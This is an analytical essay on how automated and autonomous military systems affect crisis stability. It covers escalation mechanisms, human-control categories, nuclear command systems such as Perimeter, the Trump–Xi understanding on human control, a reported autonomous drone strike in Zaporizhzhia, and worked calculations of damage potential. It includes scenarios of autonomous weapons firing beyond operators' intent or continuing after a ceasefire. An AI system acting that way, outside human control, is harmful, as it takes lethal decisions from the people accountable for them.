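# Keeping Automated and Autonomous Military Systems Stable in Crises: Design and Operating Practice

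## How automated systems can make a crisis worse

Armed forces have long used weapons that act partly on their own. A naval mine explodes when a ship passes over it, and a warship's last-ditch gun can fire on an incoming missile before a sailor gives the order. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) counted at least 30 countries that had defences of this kind on bases or vehicles, with a person supervising. Newer systems do much more. In Ukraine, drones carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides, and software that recognises targets or helps a drone navigate has become routine, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary announced a military command for such systems, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates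 ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

Automated and autonomous weapons could turn a tense standoff into a war that neither government chose. Most discussion of these weapons is instead about the law of war and the ethics of killing by machine.

### Stability and escalation

In a simple hypothetical confrontation, countries A and B both claim a shoal and the waters around it. Each keeps one crewed frigate and twelve small uncrewed missile boats there. A also has four armed uncrewed submersibles on patrol, out of radio contact for days at a time. Neither government wants a war over the shoal or intends to give up its claim.

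Crisis stability means that neither side in a confrontation feels pressed to strike first. In an invented example, sides A and B confront each other at sea, and A's commander has twelve boats and cares only about how many survive. If A fires first, ten survive. If A waits, all twelve survive if B holds fire, but only three survive if B fires. Let p be the chance that B is about to fire. Waiting then leaves 12 − 9p boats on average, so firing first looks better once p passes 2/9, about 22 per cent. If better protection lets nine boats survive B's first salvo, the threshold rises to two in three. A real commander would also consider the harm from the war itself, which raises the threshold further. Crisis stability can therefore be weakened both by a heavy penalty for waiting and by a belief, right or wrong, that the other side is about to fire.

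Strategic stability is the wider condition in which war, especially nuclear war, would start only by deliberate choice, not by accident or from fear of being struck first. A and B could still fight under this condition if one of them decided that the shoal was worth a war.

Inadvertent escalation is a rise in the level of conflict caused by acts that were not meant to raise it. For example, A's boat swerves to avoid a fishing vessel, B's software classifies the swerve as an attack run, and B fires a missile. Whether an act raises the level of conflict depends on limits that both sides recognise, an idea that an essay on the Australian defence website The Forge takes from the escalation theorist Richard Smoke. Around the shoal, both navies might tolerate jamming and even ramming, but a sailor's death would exceed those limits.

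The term "unintended engagement" is narrower and means a use of force against something the human operators did not mean to attack. The US definition, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, also includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. An unintended engagement may not escalate a crisis if the other side accepts an apology, and a crisis can escalate even when every weapon hits what its operators told it to hit.

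### Control and complexity

Scharre and Horowitz distinguish three relationships between a person and a machine. A semi-autonomous system, with a human "in the loop", engages only targets that a person has selected or approved. A's boat would track a contact, stop, and fire only if an officer on the frigate agreed. A supervised autonomous system has a human "on the loop", so the boat would select and engage targets while the officer watched and could stop it. A fully autonomous system selects and engages targets with the human "out of the loop", unable to step in while it runs. A's submersibles are fully autonomous if they have orders to attack on their own. A system's type can change within seconds. If B jams the radio link to a supervised boat and the boat keeps choosing targets, it becomes fully autonomous.

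The words "automatic", "automated" and "autonomous" often describe how complicated a machine is. In Scharre and Horowitz's account, "automatic" usually means a simple mechanical response, as in a toaster or a trip wire. "Automated" means a more elaborate system that runs on rules, such as a programmable thermostat. Some people reserve "autonomous" for machines that learn or direct themselves in ways nobody could predict by reading the code. No clear boundary separates these grades, and none of them determines who is in control. Nobody can intervene once a mine is armed, though it is about as simple as a weapon gets, while a boat with the most advanced target recognition may still wait for an officer's approval before every shot. The task also matters, since a mine can sink a ship even though it works, like a toaster, by a simple switch with no person in the loop.

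Governments have not agreed on any of this vocabulary. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, and *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes the same disagreement around the Pentagon's own terms. The American rules are in the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous functions. The directive does not require a human in the loop, as Horowitz (2025) pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, although people often cite it as if it did. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, and CSIS wants the new text to cover the software that assigns targets to a whole force as well as the drones that fly to those targets. The loose vocabulary also affects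 how to read the evidence on escalation. The Forge, for instance, counts remotely piloted drones as "automated systems", although a person flies them and decides when they fire.

### From machine behaviour to escalation

Writers on the subject most often cite speed as the way automated systems can make a crisis worse. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, gives the example of the Phalanx, a gun that defends US Navy ships against missiles. The ship could be lost while the gun waits for a sailor's approval, so the crew can set it to fire by itself. When whole fleets work this way, a person on the loop has the authority to intervene but no time to do so. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, warns that a small blunder could then grow into a catastrophe before anyone can step in. Commanders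 who see the danger may still hand over control because they expect their opponent to do the same.

A machine can also do harm by working exactly as designed. CNAS imagines a government telling its forces to "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". A human captain can weigh both parts of that order and set aside a standing instruction that no longer makes sense. An autonomous boat programmed to fire on anything that comes within 500 metres will fire on a drifting vessel with a dead engine. CNAS added that even the most advanced AI could not understand broad guidance, which was fair in 2021 but is much less so now. Any system whose rules were fixed before the crisis still has this problem, because nobody can foresee every encounter.

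When two such systems face each other, neither side can predict the result. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer 2017) describes two swarms at close quarters whose software must react to signs of attack in a fraction of a second. A glint of sunlight that resembles a rocket flame could start an exchange of fire. Commercial software has already produced runaway loops of this sort. In 2011 two booksellers' pricing programs on Amazon, each responding to the other, raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million. Automated trading also played an essential part in the stock market crash of May 2010. Hostile navies cannot test their programs together, as the booksellers could have, and Leys observes that by the time one navy has studied the other's software in action, a newer version may have replaced it.

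Identical units can fail together. Twelve boats with the same software will tend to interpret an odd radar return the same way, whereas twelve human captains will interpret it differently and some will hesitate. If each boat had an independent 1 per cent chance of mistaking the return for an attack, any given pair would make the mistake together once in 10,000 encounters. If the mistake came from a shared flaw, the pair would make it together closer to once in 100, and each boat's report would seem to confirm the other's. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault makes several supposedly independent parts fail at once. It raises the damage potential, meaning the harm a failing system could do before someone can stop or correct it.

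To end a fight, each side has to promise credibly that it will stop shooting, which a government cannot do if it cannot reach its own weapons. In one of Leys's invented scenarios, the United States sends autonomous submersibles into the South China Sea with orders to sink Chinese warships, and the fighting destroys the satellites that would carry new orders. Two weeks later the two governments agree to a ceasefire. A submersible that has not received new orders sinks a Chinese cruiser, American officials have to admit that they cannot stop the rest, and China walks out of the talks.

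Last, the opponent may not be able to tell an accident from an attack. The same scenario opens with an American drone firing on a Chinese air-defence system. The clash destroys both machines and the records that might have explained why either acted. Even where records survive, an adversary has little reason to trust a log the other side's engineers produced. If all twelve of A's boats fire at once because of a shared fault, B sees what looks very much like a planned salvo.

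### Whether autonomy destabilises at all

Altmann and Sauer think these dangers will outweigh any benefit. The first danger they expect is an arms race. The parts for autonomous weapons come largely from civilian industry (the price of the laser sensors in self-driving cars had fallen from five figures to a few hundred dollars), and autonomy is mostly software, which a rival can copy or steal. Restraint by one side may not last. They cite Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, who said in 2016 that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines but might have to reconsider if a competitor did.

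Altmann and Sauer argue that speed removes the pause in which people have caught errors. A ballistic missile takes 10 to 30 minutes to arrive, and more than once in the Cold War, as in the Soviet false alarm of 1983, someone used that time to conclude that a warning was wrong. Swarms that face each other across a few kilometres leave no such pause. Altmann and Sauer also argue that autonomous weapons make a first strike more attractive because they put no soldiers at risk, can be cheap enough to throw away, and can attack from many directions at once in numbers that overwhelm a defence. In the shoal example, such attacks would reduce the number of A's boats that survive B's first salvo. If that number falls from three to none, the threshold for shooting first drops from 22 per cent to 17. They also worry about nuclear forces, since small drones could attack radars, antennas and missile launchers.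 Even if an attacker had little faith in such a strike, the possibility of one would make nuclear-armed rivals more nervous.

Much of this is extrapolation, because Altmann and Sauer were writing in 2017, when by their own account such weapons were not yet in service. They limit their claim about escalation to opponents who both have them. The arms race is also open to question. Leys expects advanced systems to spread slowly because they are so complex. CNAS thought in 2021 that talk of an arms race was overblown and that military spending on AI was modest, though the large sums the Pentagon has since requested make that view look dated. It is hard to tell how far the technology has come. CSIS states in one passage that no one has fielded complete autonomy on board a drone, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The case for striking first is also incomplete,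 because a large, scattered swarm of cheap boats may be hard to destroy in one blow, and a force that can survive a first strike has less reason to launch one.

Survival is also central to Horowitz (2026), *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, which deals mainly with nuclear forces. Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging weapons at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, argues that a state's willingness to take risks with AI depends on how far it trusts its second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A state that is sure its submarines would survive gains little by letting an algorithm judge whether missiles are on their way, while one that fears losing its leaders and launchers in the first minutes may want machines that respond faster than people can. Horowitz sees this pattern in American reluctance to automate the core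 of the nuclear system and in Russian interest in uncrewed nuclear-armed craft. He suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would be more tempted to automate, and autocrats who distrust their own officers have a further reason to do so.

AI could also weaken that confidence. Drones and sensor networks that tracked mobile launchers and missile submarines would threaten the forces on which retaliation depends. Horowitz doubts that this is close. An attacker has to find every launcher, pass the positions on and strike before the launchers move, and small underwater drones lack the power and communications to follow a submarine for long. But states act on what they fear as well as on what is technically possible. A fast conventional war could have a similar effect if a government came to believe it might lose before it had time to think. Such a government might adopt launch on warning,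 which means firing before the enemy's missiles land, or authorize commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons.

Horowitz also considers how well people's trust in a technology matches its performance. When a technology is new, people tend to trust it too much and show automation bias, accepting a machine's output when other evidence should have raised doubt. Horowitz considers this period the most dangerous for stability. After accidents and disappointment, a "trust gap" opens in which people rely on the technology less than it deserves. Union generals in the American Civil War, for example, kept to muzzle-loading rifles when better ones were ready. In a nuclear crisis, the equivalent mistake would be to ignore a good system that could have exposed a false warning. With experience, trust comes to match performance, and both kinds of error become rarer. A little excess doubt may even be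 useful when the task is detecting a missile attack.

The curve explains how pessimists and optimists could both be right at different times, but it is much harder to use as a forecast. Horowitz acknowledges that the curve is notional, and a navy has no way to measure where it stands on it. A and B may also be at different points, with one trusting its boats too much and the other too little. Horowitz says that military use of AI is too new to support even a weak empirical claim about its effect on nuclear stability.

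Automated systems could also make a crisis safer, partly by improving the information leaders have. CNAS suggests that AI could make miscalculation less likely by giving governments a clearer picture of each other's forces, but warns that military power is harder to judge when it lies in software. Horowitz adds that recognizing a missile launch faster could give leaders more minutes to think. Better sensors would help A's commander estimate p more accurately and fire less often out of mistaken fear.

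The case also draws on evidence that countries may react less strongly when an incident involves a machine with no crew. Leys compares two events of 2016. Iran's detention of ten American sailors in January caused an outcry in the United States, while China's seizure of a US Navy underwater drone in December drew a muted public response. According to The Forge's summary of war games and surveys by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, participants retaliated less aggressively for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a crewed aircraft. Leys also sees a possible benefit in the difficulty of telling an accident from an attack, because a government that wants to avoid escalation can choose to believe the other side's claim of a malfunction.

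But if losing a machine is less serious than losing a crew, leaders may put machines at risk more often, and opponents may be readier to attack them. The Forge calls this a moral hazard and offers three cases. In 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria, then bombed the base it came from. Syrian missiles brought down one of the Israeli jets, and Israel struck again, more widely. In 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone. President Trump ordered a strike in return but cancelled it within an hour of its launch, and the United States turned to cyberattacks. In 2023 a Russian fighter collided with an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea while trying to dump fuel on it. The Forge infers that the lack of a crew emboldened the attackers, which is plausible, but it has no direct evidence of what Iranian or Russian commanders were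 thinking. The cases also partly fit the calmer reading, since the 2019 strike never took place and the widest Israeli attacks in 2018 followed the loss of a crewed jet. Like Lin-Greenberg's games, they show what happens when no one is on board, but they reveal little about machines that choose their own targets.

Leys guesses that autonomous patrols would make crises over disputed territory "more likely but less dangerous". If uncrewed boats triple the number of incidents around the shoal, the overall risk of escalation falls only if each incident is less than a third as likely to escalate as before. Lin-Greenberg's work bears on how likely incidents are to escalate, but for drones with human pilots. For autonomous boats, both the number of incidents and the likelihood that each would escalate are still guesses.

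## Deciding which decisions to leave to people

A navy has to decide what its uncrewed boats may do on their own before anyone knows how often incidents will occur or how many will escalate. This is easier to decide for one function at a time than for a whole weapon. Each of A's boats steers, follows contacts, assesses which ones are threats, jams radars, shoots at incoming missiles and shoots at ships, and these functions need different amounts of human control. The navy must also decide how much human control is needed over the software that assigns targets to the whole force.

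### A sorting procedure

Four questions cover most of what matters about a function:

1. Can anyone undo the act? A boat that turns away can turn back, but nobody can reverse a sailor's death.
2. How much time is there? Count the seconds from the first sign of danger to the last moment at which acting still helps, then subtract the time the machine needs to detect and identify the threat. A person would have whatever is left.
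3. Will the opponent read the act as a political choice? Jamming around the shoal looks like routine friction. A missile that lands in a port looks like an order from the capital, even if a software fault launched it.
4. How much context does the act need? A radar can measure how fast an object is approaching. It cannot detect that two foreign ministers agreed on a truce an hour ago.

Software can act alone when the act is easy to undo, looks routine to the opponent and needs no information beyond what the sensors supply. Otherwise, a person should approve each act, unless it has to happen faster than a person can respond. In that case, a person can approve it in advance if the sensors supply enough context and the opponent would recognise the act as self-defence. The person does this by switching on an automatic mode for a set time and place, and stays ready to switch it off.

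A shortage of time alone does not justify automatic fire. If firing would look like a political act, or whether to fire depends on things the sensors cannot detect, the commander has to find more time, for instance by keeping the unit farther from the opponent. If that is not possible, the commander has to accept that the unit may not survive.

The answers are judgements, and the one about the opponent is partly a guess. Acts that are harmless one at a time can look threatening together. Any of A's boats can reverse a 500-metre move towards B's frigate, but if all twelve move together, B's captain sees an attack forming. A fire-control radar is just as easy to switch off again, but switching it on may be the last thing a ship does before it launches a missile. The questions therefore have to cover what the whole force does, as the opponent would see it, and someone has to ask them again when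 a quiet patrol becomes a crisis.

### Four cases

| Function | Can anyone undo it? | Time for a person | How the opponent would read it | Context needed | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ship shoots down incoming missiles | No, but it normally destroys only missiles | Seconds | As self-defence | Little | The captain, in advance, by switching on an automatic mode |
| A patrol drone under fire shoots back | Not if it kills someone | Seconds, with only a machine at risk | Possibly as an order to fight | A good deal | A person, each time |
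| A force strikes first across a border | No | Usually hours or days | As a decision for war | A great deal | Political leaders |
| A state uses nuclear weapons | No | Minutes at worst | As the gravest choice a government can make | A great deal | The national leader, with people carrying out the order |

In missile defence, the time available for a human decision can vary widely. Suppose a frigate's radar detects a missile 18 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second, and the ship has to fire before the missile comes within 3 kilometres. The missile covers those 15 kilometres in 50 seconds. If detection and identification take 10 seconds, an officer has 40 left, enough to check one track and approve the shot. A missile three times as fast leaves less than 7 seconds, and four of the slower missiles at once leave 10 seconds each. The same ship may therefore need an officer's approval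 for each shot in one attack and automatic fire in another. Automatic fire is tolerable here because very few things fly that fast and that low, straight at a warship. Near a busy airport, where a crewed aircraft might briefly fit that description, the captain has more reason to keep the automatic mode off.

A patrol drone that comes under fire also has only seconds to respond, but it has no crew to save. It can turn away, record the attack and report it without human approval. Shooting back is different because the people below may be soldiers, a coast guard firing warning shots or frightened fishermen, and their government may think the drone was ordered to fight. As a rough calculation, suppose that shooting back would save a $2 million drone half the time, for an average saving of $1 million per incident. If a clash would cost $500 million, shooting back pays only if it starts a clash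 in fewer than one in 500 incidents, and no navy can measure a risk that small in advance. The answer changes if the drone is escorting a crewed ship, because the attack then threatens lives and the case is closer to missile defence.

The side that strikes first chooses when to attack, so if it is short of time, that is usually because it is afraid to wait. Software that estimated the chance of an attack by B, and fired once the estimate passed the 22 per cent threshold from the shoal example, would start a war based on a guess about B's intentions. Protecting the boats better reduces the time pressure and leaves the decision with people. Once leaders have ordered an attack, software can plan routes and coordinate arrival times. It can also call the attack off, since leaders can order it again later, though with less surprise.

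A force can also make a first strike without thinking of it as one. Suppose A's and B's boats have already exchanged fire near the shoal, and A's software ranks targets by threat and distance. The top target may be a missile battery on B's coast. Hitting it makes tactical sense, but it turns a clash at sea into an attack on B's homeland. A person should decide whether to strike any target across the border, even during a fight that a person has already approved.

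### Nuclear use

Nuclear use differs from a conventional first strike mainly in the time leaders have to decide, which may be only minutes. A government that fears losing its leaders before they can order retaliation may want a machine to ensure that it happens anyway.

The best-known attempt is Perimeter, a Soviet system from the Cold War. In most accounts, according to Horowitz, Perimeter would notify the Soviet General Staff if it detected a nuclear attack, then check for a response. If none came, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and fire communication rockets to tell officers on watch to launch at the United States. Researchers disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. How much it left to a machine depends on whether leaders had to switch it on during a crisis and whether the officers who received launch authority could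 decline to use it. If both were true, Perimeter was closer to an order given in advance than to a machine that could start a nuclear war alone.

The United States automated a later step, the delivery of the launch order. A person had to activate its Emergency Action Message system, which then sent the order to dispersed commanders automatically. Perimeter, on the usual account, would also have treated silence as a sign that nobody was left to decide.

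Requiring both an apparent attack and silence from the General Staff is a much weaker safeguard if one event can cause both a false alarm and the silence. This would be a common-cause failure, and nobody could correct the system's mistake. Suppose, with invented figures, that the sensors have a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly reporting a nuclear attack during a crisis, and that a fault silences the General Staff 1 time in 100. If the two are independent, they coincide once in 100,000 crises. But heavy conventional bombing of the capital might both mislead the sensors and cut the lines to headquarters. If half of the false reports come with silence for that reason, the two coincide once in 2,000 crises, fifty times as often.

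A device like Perimeter could also make a crisis more stable. Leaders who are sure that their forces would retaliate even if the leaders were killed have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning, as Horowitz's argument about second-strike capability implies. This benefit depends on the device not activating by mistake. Survivable submarines and protected communications can give leaders much of the same confidence without relying on a machine to infer that they are dead.

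Nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft raise a related problem, because no one on board can question an order or notice that something is wrong. In 2018 President Putin described a nuclear-armed underwater vehicle, now called Poseidon, that could in theory wait for years near an enemy's coast. Horowitz notes that its existence and its closeness to deployment are disputed. The United States chose not to pursue an uncrewed nuclear role for its B-21 bomber. Robin Rand, then head of the Air Force's Global Strike Command, said in 2016 that he liked "the man in the loop", particularly for the nuclear mission. Horowitz expects most governments to share this preference, since leaders dislike limiting their own options and armed forces want full control over their most destructive weapons.

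#### Promises about human control

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper on responsible nuclear practices to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms. Horowitz counts all four states as having promised to keep AI out of key decisions about nuclear weapons, but does not list Russia, North Korea or Pakistan. Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports that Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026 in declaring that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", but that statement does not cover who or what may order a nuclear strike.

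The promises also differ in how much of the decision process they cover. Software that only informs a decision, for example by reporting an attack or listing targets, can still leave a person little to decide. A president might have four minutes to choose among three strike options in response to a single warning, with the warning and the options all coming from the same software. A person really makes the decision only if they can realistically refuse and have some evidence besides the software's conclusion.

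The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review, which Horowitz quotes, went furthest on this point, promising a human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use. That covers some of the information as well as the order, though people could disagree about which actions are "critical". For example, an algorithm that only removes noise from radar data might not seem critical, but it could remove a real signal by mistake.

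Congress chose narrower wording in the defence act for fiscal 2025. Section 1638, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, supports using AI for early warning, planning and modelling how weapons in the stockpile work. It also makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checks that confirm an order is genuine and the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decisions on nuclear use. The section sets no penalty and assigns no body to check compliance. It more clearly protects human action after the president has decided than it protects the president's own judgement from poor information.

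The Senate Armed Services Committee's proposal for fiscal 2027 would go further on launch decisions. The committee finished its draft on 10 June 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", which a bipartisan group in Congress had sought in 2023. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban AI from nuclear targeting, but the committee's draft would not. Targeting matters for escalation because an opponent may respond very differently to a strike near its capital than to one on a remote airfield. Under the committee's draft, software could recommend either strike as long as a person gave the order.

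None of this was law by mid-November. The House passed its own defence bill by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, a week after a vote to open debate in the Senate failed, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Senator Tim Kaine, a member of the Senate committee, expected Congress to settle the act together with the defence budget, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*.

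### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi appear to have extended the idea of human control beyond nuclear weapons when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. The American account comes from Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, who described the understanding on CNBC on 20 November. The agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA, the US government-funded broadcaster.

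Bessent described the agreement between Trump and Xi in more than one way, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said that humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes" ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI). In the same sentence he said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later he said that no major military operation "should be launched without a human being involved".

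These versions of the rule would permit different things. If humans must take part in any military decision, the frigate's crew cannot leave its missile defence on automatic, unless switching it on counts as taking part. If the rule covers only major actions, automatic defence is clearly acceptable, but it is unclear whether an uncrewed boat that sinks one of B's frigates on its own would breach the rule. If a person only has to help launch a major operation, an admiral could send out all twelve boats and let them choose every target.

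China gave a different account again, saying that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). That phrase covers civilian as well as military AI and has no threshold for "major" actions, but it does not specify which acts need a person's approval. A government could therefore claim to control a weapon because it wrote the rules or can switch the weapon off. China's defence ministry made a similar statement in March 2026, saying that weapons must remain under human control, Outlook India reported. Beijing has also supported UN talks on autonomous weapons.

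"Major" could refer to the number of weapons, the number of deaths, the target or the likely political effect. For crisis stability the political effect matters most, since one missile fired across a border can do more harm than a large exchange of jamming. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work in practice or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be …*. Monitoring would be hard even with a clear definition, because a boat that waits for approval can look identical from outside to one that does not. The Arms Control Association observes that the Pentagon's existing requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment" has also lacked a clear definition.

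The understanding may still be a useful starting point, because the two navies could work through concrete cases such as those around the shoal. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. He also said there is still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or escalate a war.

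### Does the faster side win?

Any rule that requires a person's approval faces a serious military objection. If A's boats wait for an officer and B's fire as soon as their software identifies a target, B will shoot first in every close encounter and may sink A's boats before the officer approves a shot. B can also jam the radio link, so that A's boats cannot receive approval and, under A's rule, cannot fire. A could not rely much on a promise from B to follow the same rule, since A could not verify it and would discover a breach only in battle.

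CSIS adds that there are too few people to staff drone strikes at the scale of modern war. A strike by one small drone in Ukraine typically takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone to watch the sensors and a commander who approves the attack, and Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. CSIS calls dependence on a link to an operator the critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems. It warns that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia learns from every engagement while others deliberate. Liao says that China's armed forces have also sought AI to act faster than their opponents. On this view, a navy that insists on human approval will drop the rule in its first serious battle, without having practised operating without it.

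A delay matters more at short range. Suppose A's officer needs 20 seconds to approve return fire and B's missiles fly at 300 metres a second, so a missile covers 6 kilometres in that time. If the boats are farther apart than that and A detects the launch at once, A's boat can fire back before it is hit. B still gets the first shot but cannot prevent the reply, so it gains less by starting the fight. Inside 6 kilometres, A may lose the boat before the officer answers. A can keep its boats farther away, or use automatic defence against missiles while a person still approves any attack on a ship.

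Jamming is a problem only if the person has to decide after the link fails. Many drones in Ukraine use machine vision to lock on to a target that an operator has already chosen, so the attack can continue through jamming near the target. Ukraine's defence ministry has described interceptor drones that work in a similar way, according to Outlook India. The operator selects an incoming drone and orders the engagement, and the interceptor then does much of the rest by itself. A navy can therefore automate flight through jamming and still have a person choose the target.

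#### The Zaporizhzhia strike

Russia appears to have automated part of the choice as well. On 6 July 2026 a drone killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times investigation, gives the evidence that no one was steering it. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which sent radio signals. Drones of this type that struck the city had cameras but no antennas for receiving an operator's commands, and investigators found small Nvidia computers inside them that cost a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian experts said they could read the terrain images stored on the computer and the code that showed what kinds of object the drone was trained to attack. They believe an operator programmed it to fly to the petrol station and pick its own final target there, probably propane tanks.

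The missing antenna proves little, since a drone without one could follow a programmed route to a fixed point, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out. The code is much stronger evidence, but it comes from Ukrainian officials and specialists, and Russia has not publicly confirmed their findings. The reporters photographed the computers in two other drones. Kateryna Bondar, who co-wrote the CSIS paper, called the strike the first documented case in which a Russian drone of this kind killed civilians, though the Polish newspaper reports that she said this depends on the findings holding up.

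The strike gives the speed argument little support. A petrol station does not move, and Russian operators had already decided to attack it. They could have marked the tanks on an image before launch and had the drone look for that spot. Letting the drone choose saved them some preparation and might have helped if the tanks had moved, but the choice was not urgent. The Insider's *В Украине впервые задокументировали гибель мирных жителей от российского дрона* reports that the drone failed to get round a building beside the station and exploded there, short of its presumed target. This one failure shows that removing the operator does not guarantee a hit, though not how often such drones succeed.

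The jamming argument is stronger. A drone that receives no commands has no control link to jam, and Russia could send such drones in waves without a pilot for each. But the same would be true if a person had picked the exact target before launch. The strike also fits within the loosest version of the Trump–Xi understanding, because people launched the attack and chose the station. It happened in the fifth year of a full-scale war, so it is not evidence of how a government would react to a similar attack in a crisis.

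#### When seconds matter

Seconds matter when a weapon is already on its way, people will die if nothing stops it, and nobody could have made the decision earlier. A missile attack on a crewed ship can meet all three conditions. The petrol station met none of them, and neither would a coastal battery that A has watched for weeks. Deciding faster about targets like these two may save staff time or allow more attacks per day. Those advantages are real in a long war, but they are weak reasons to let software start a war.

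The hardest case is a moving target in an area where communications are jammed. Suppose one of B's mobile missile launchers comes out of hiding for ten minutes. If A's drone has a working link, an officer has plenty of time to approve an attack. If B is jamming the link, nobody can approve an attack on that particular launcher, so A must either let it go or let the drone attack anything that looks like a launcher. In open war, a commander might let the drone do this within tight limits on place and time. Before any shots have been fired, A usually loses less by letting the launcher go, because an attack that no one approved could start the war.

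## Setting limits on each mission

A navy that lets a boat fire on its own, even only in self-defence, must still decide how much the boat may do before a person checks on it. It does this by setting operating limits for each mission on targets, area, time, number of engagements and number of units. These limits restrict the harm from mistakes that happen despite good sensors and thorough tests.

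### Damage potential

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) distinguishes the chance that a weapon fails from its damage potential, the harm it could do before someone stops or corrects it. Damage potential depends first on the inherent hazard, which is how much harm the task could do if it went wrong in a particular place. A 2,000-pound bomb is more hazardous than a taser, and a self-driving car is more hazardous in a crowded street than on a closed track. Damage potential also grows with the time from failure to correction, which includes the time a person needs to realise that something is wrong and any delay on the communications link. The weapon's speed of engagement and ammunition determine how many targets it can hit in that time, and its reach determines where those targets can be. Finally, damage potential grows with the number of identical units in operation,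 because a software flaw in one is probably in all of them.

Supervision reduces damage potential only if the supervisor can react in time. Scharre gives the example of a steering wheel in a self-driving car, which is a real safeguard when the car is slow and the driver is attentive, but gives only the illusion of control when the driver is inattentive in dense motorway traffic.

Two weapons that attack radars show how much reach and time matter. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, and its crew must fire it at a known or likely radar. The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a drone that circles an area until it detects a radar, then dives into it. It can stay up for more than two and a half hours, and its operators need only a rough idea of where radars might be.

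If both weapons had the same flaw and mistook civilian radars for military ones, each could still destroy only one target, because neither can attack twice. But the Harpy would be more likely to hit a civilian radar, because it searches for hours, while the HARM flies for only a few minutes and has a narrow field of view. A HARM crew can also consider whether the particular radar they are attacking stands next to a block of flats, whereas a Harpy's operators can judge only whether it is acceptable to attack radars in that area in general. After a mistaken strike, the operators of either weapon can stop launching more, but they may have no way to recall Harpys already in the air.

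An autonomous drone that carried several radar-hunting missiles would have a higher damage potential than either, because it could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of missiles. Scharre imagines one that could stay aloft for 8 to 24 hours. Commanders would also be tempted to use such a drone differently. Launching a Harpy is a decision to attack, because it can't be recovered. A drone that can return can go on patrol before any fighting starts, and whoever sends it out armed and active may be letting it decide whether to start the fighting. Scharre thinks states could well do this during a crisis, because such a drone puts no crew at risk and can defend itself when an opponent jams its communications link.

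### A worked example

Suppose a launcher holds 16 rounds and fires one every 10 seconds. If its supervisor needs 60 seconds to notice a fault and stop it, the launcher can make 6 wrong engagements. If 50 launchers share the fault and something triggers it in all of them at once, they can make 300. Limiting each launcher to 2 targets per human authorisation reduces the total to 100.

More generally, let N be the number of units, M the rounds each one carries, r the seconds between engagements, T the seconds until someone stops the units, and c the number of engagements each authorisation allows. The worst case is about N × min(M, T/r, c) engagements. Only the smallest of the three bracketed terms affects the result. For instance, halving the ammunition to 8 rounds does not reduce the worst case if a supervisor can stop each launcher after 6.

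A slow link changes which number is smallest. The table shows the number of wrong engagements if jamming adds 80 seconds to the supervisor's response, for a total of 140 seconds, and if it cuts the link altogether.

| Limit | Stopped after 60 seconds | Stopped after 140 seconds | Link lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the 16 rounds carried | 300 | 700 | 800 |
| Half the ammunition | 300 | 400 | 400 |
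| Half the rate of fire | 150 | 350 | 800 |
| Half as many launchers | 150 | 350 | 400 |
| Two engagements per authorisation | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The cap on engagements helps most when the link is slow, because the launcher counts its own shots and can stop without receiving a message. Slower fire helps only if someone eventually intervenes, because launchers with no link will still use up their ammunition, only over a longer time.

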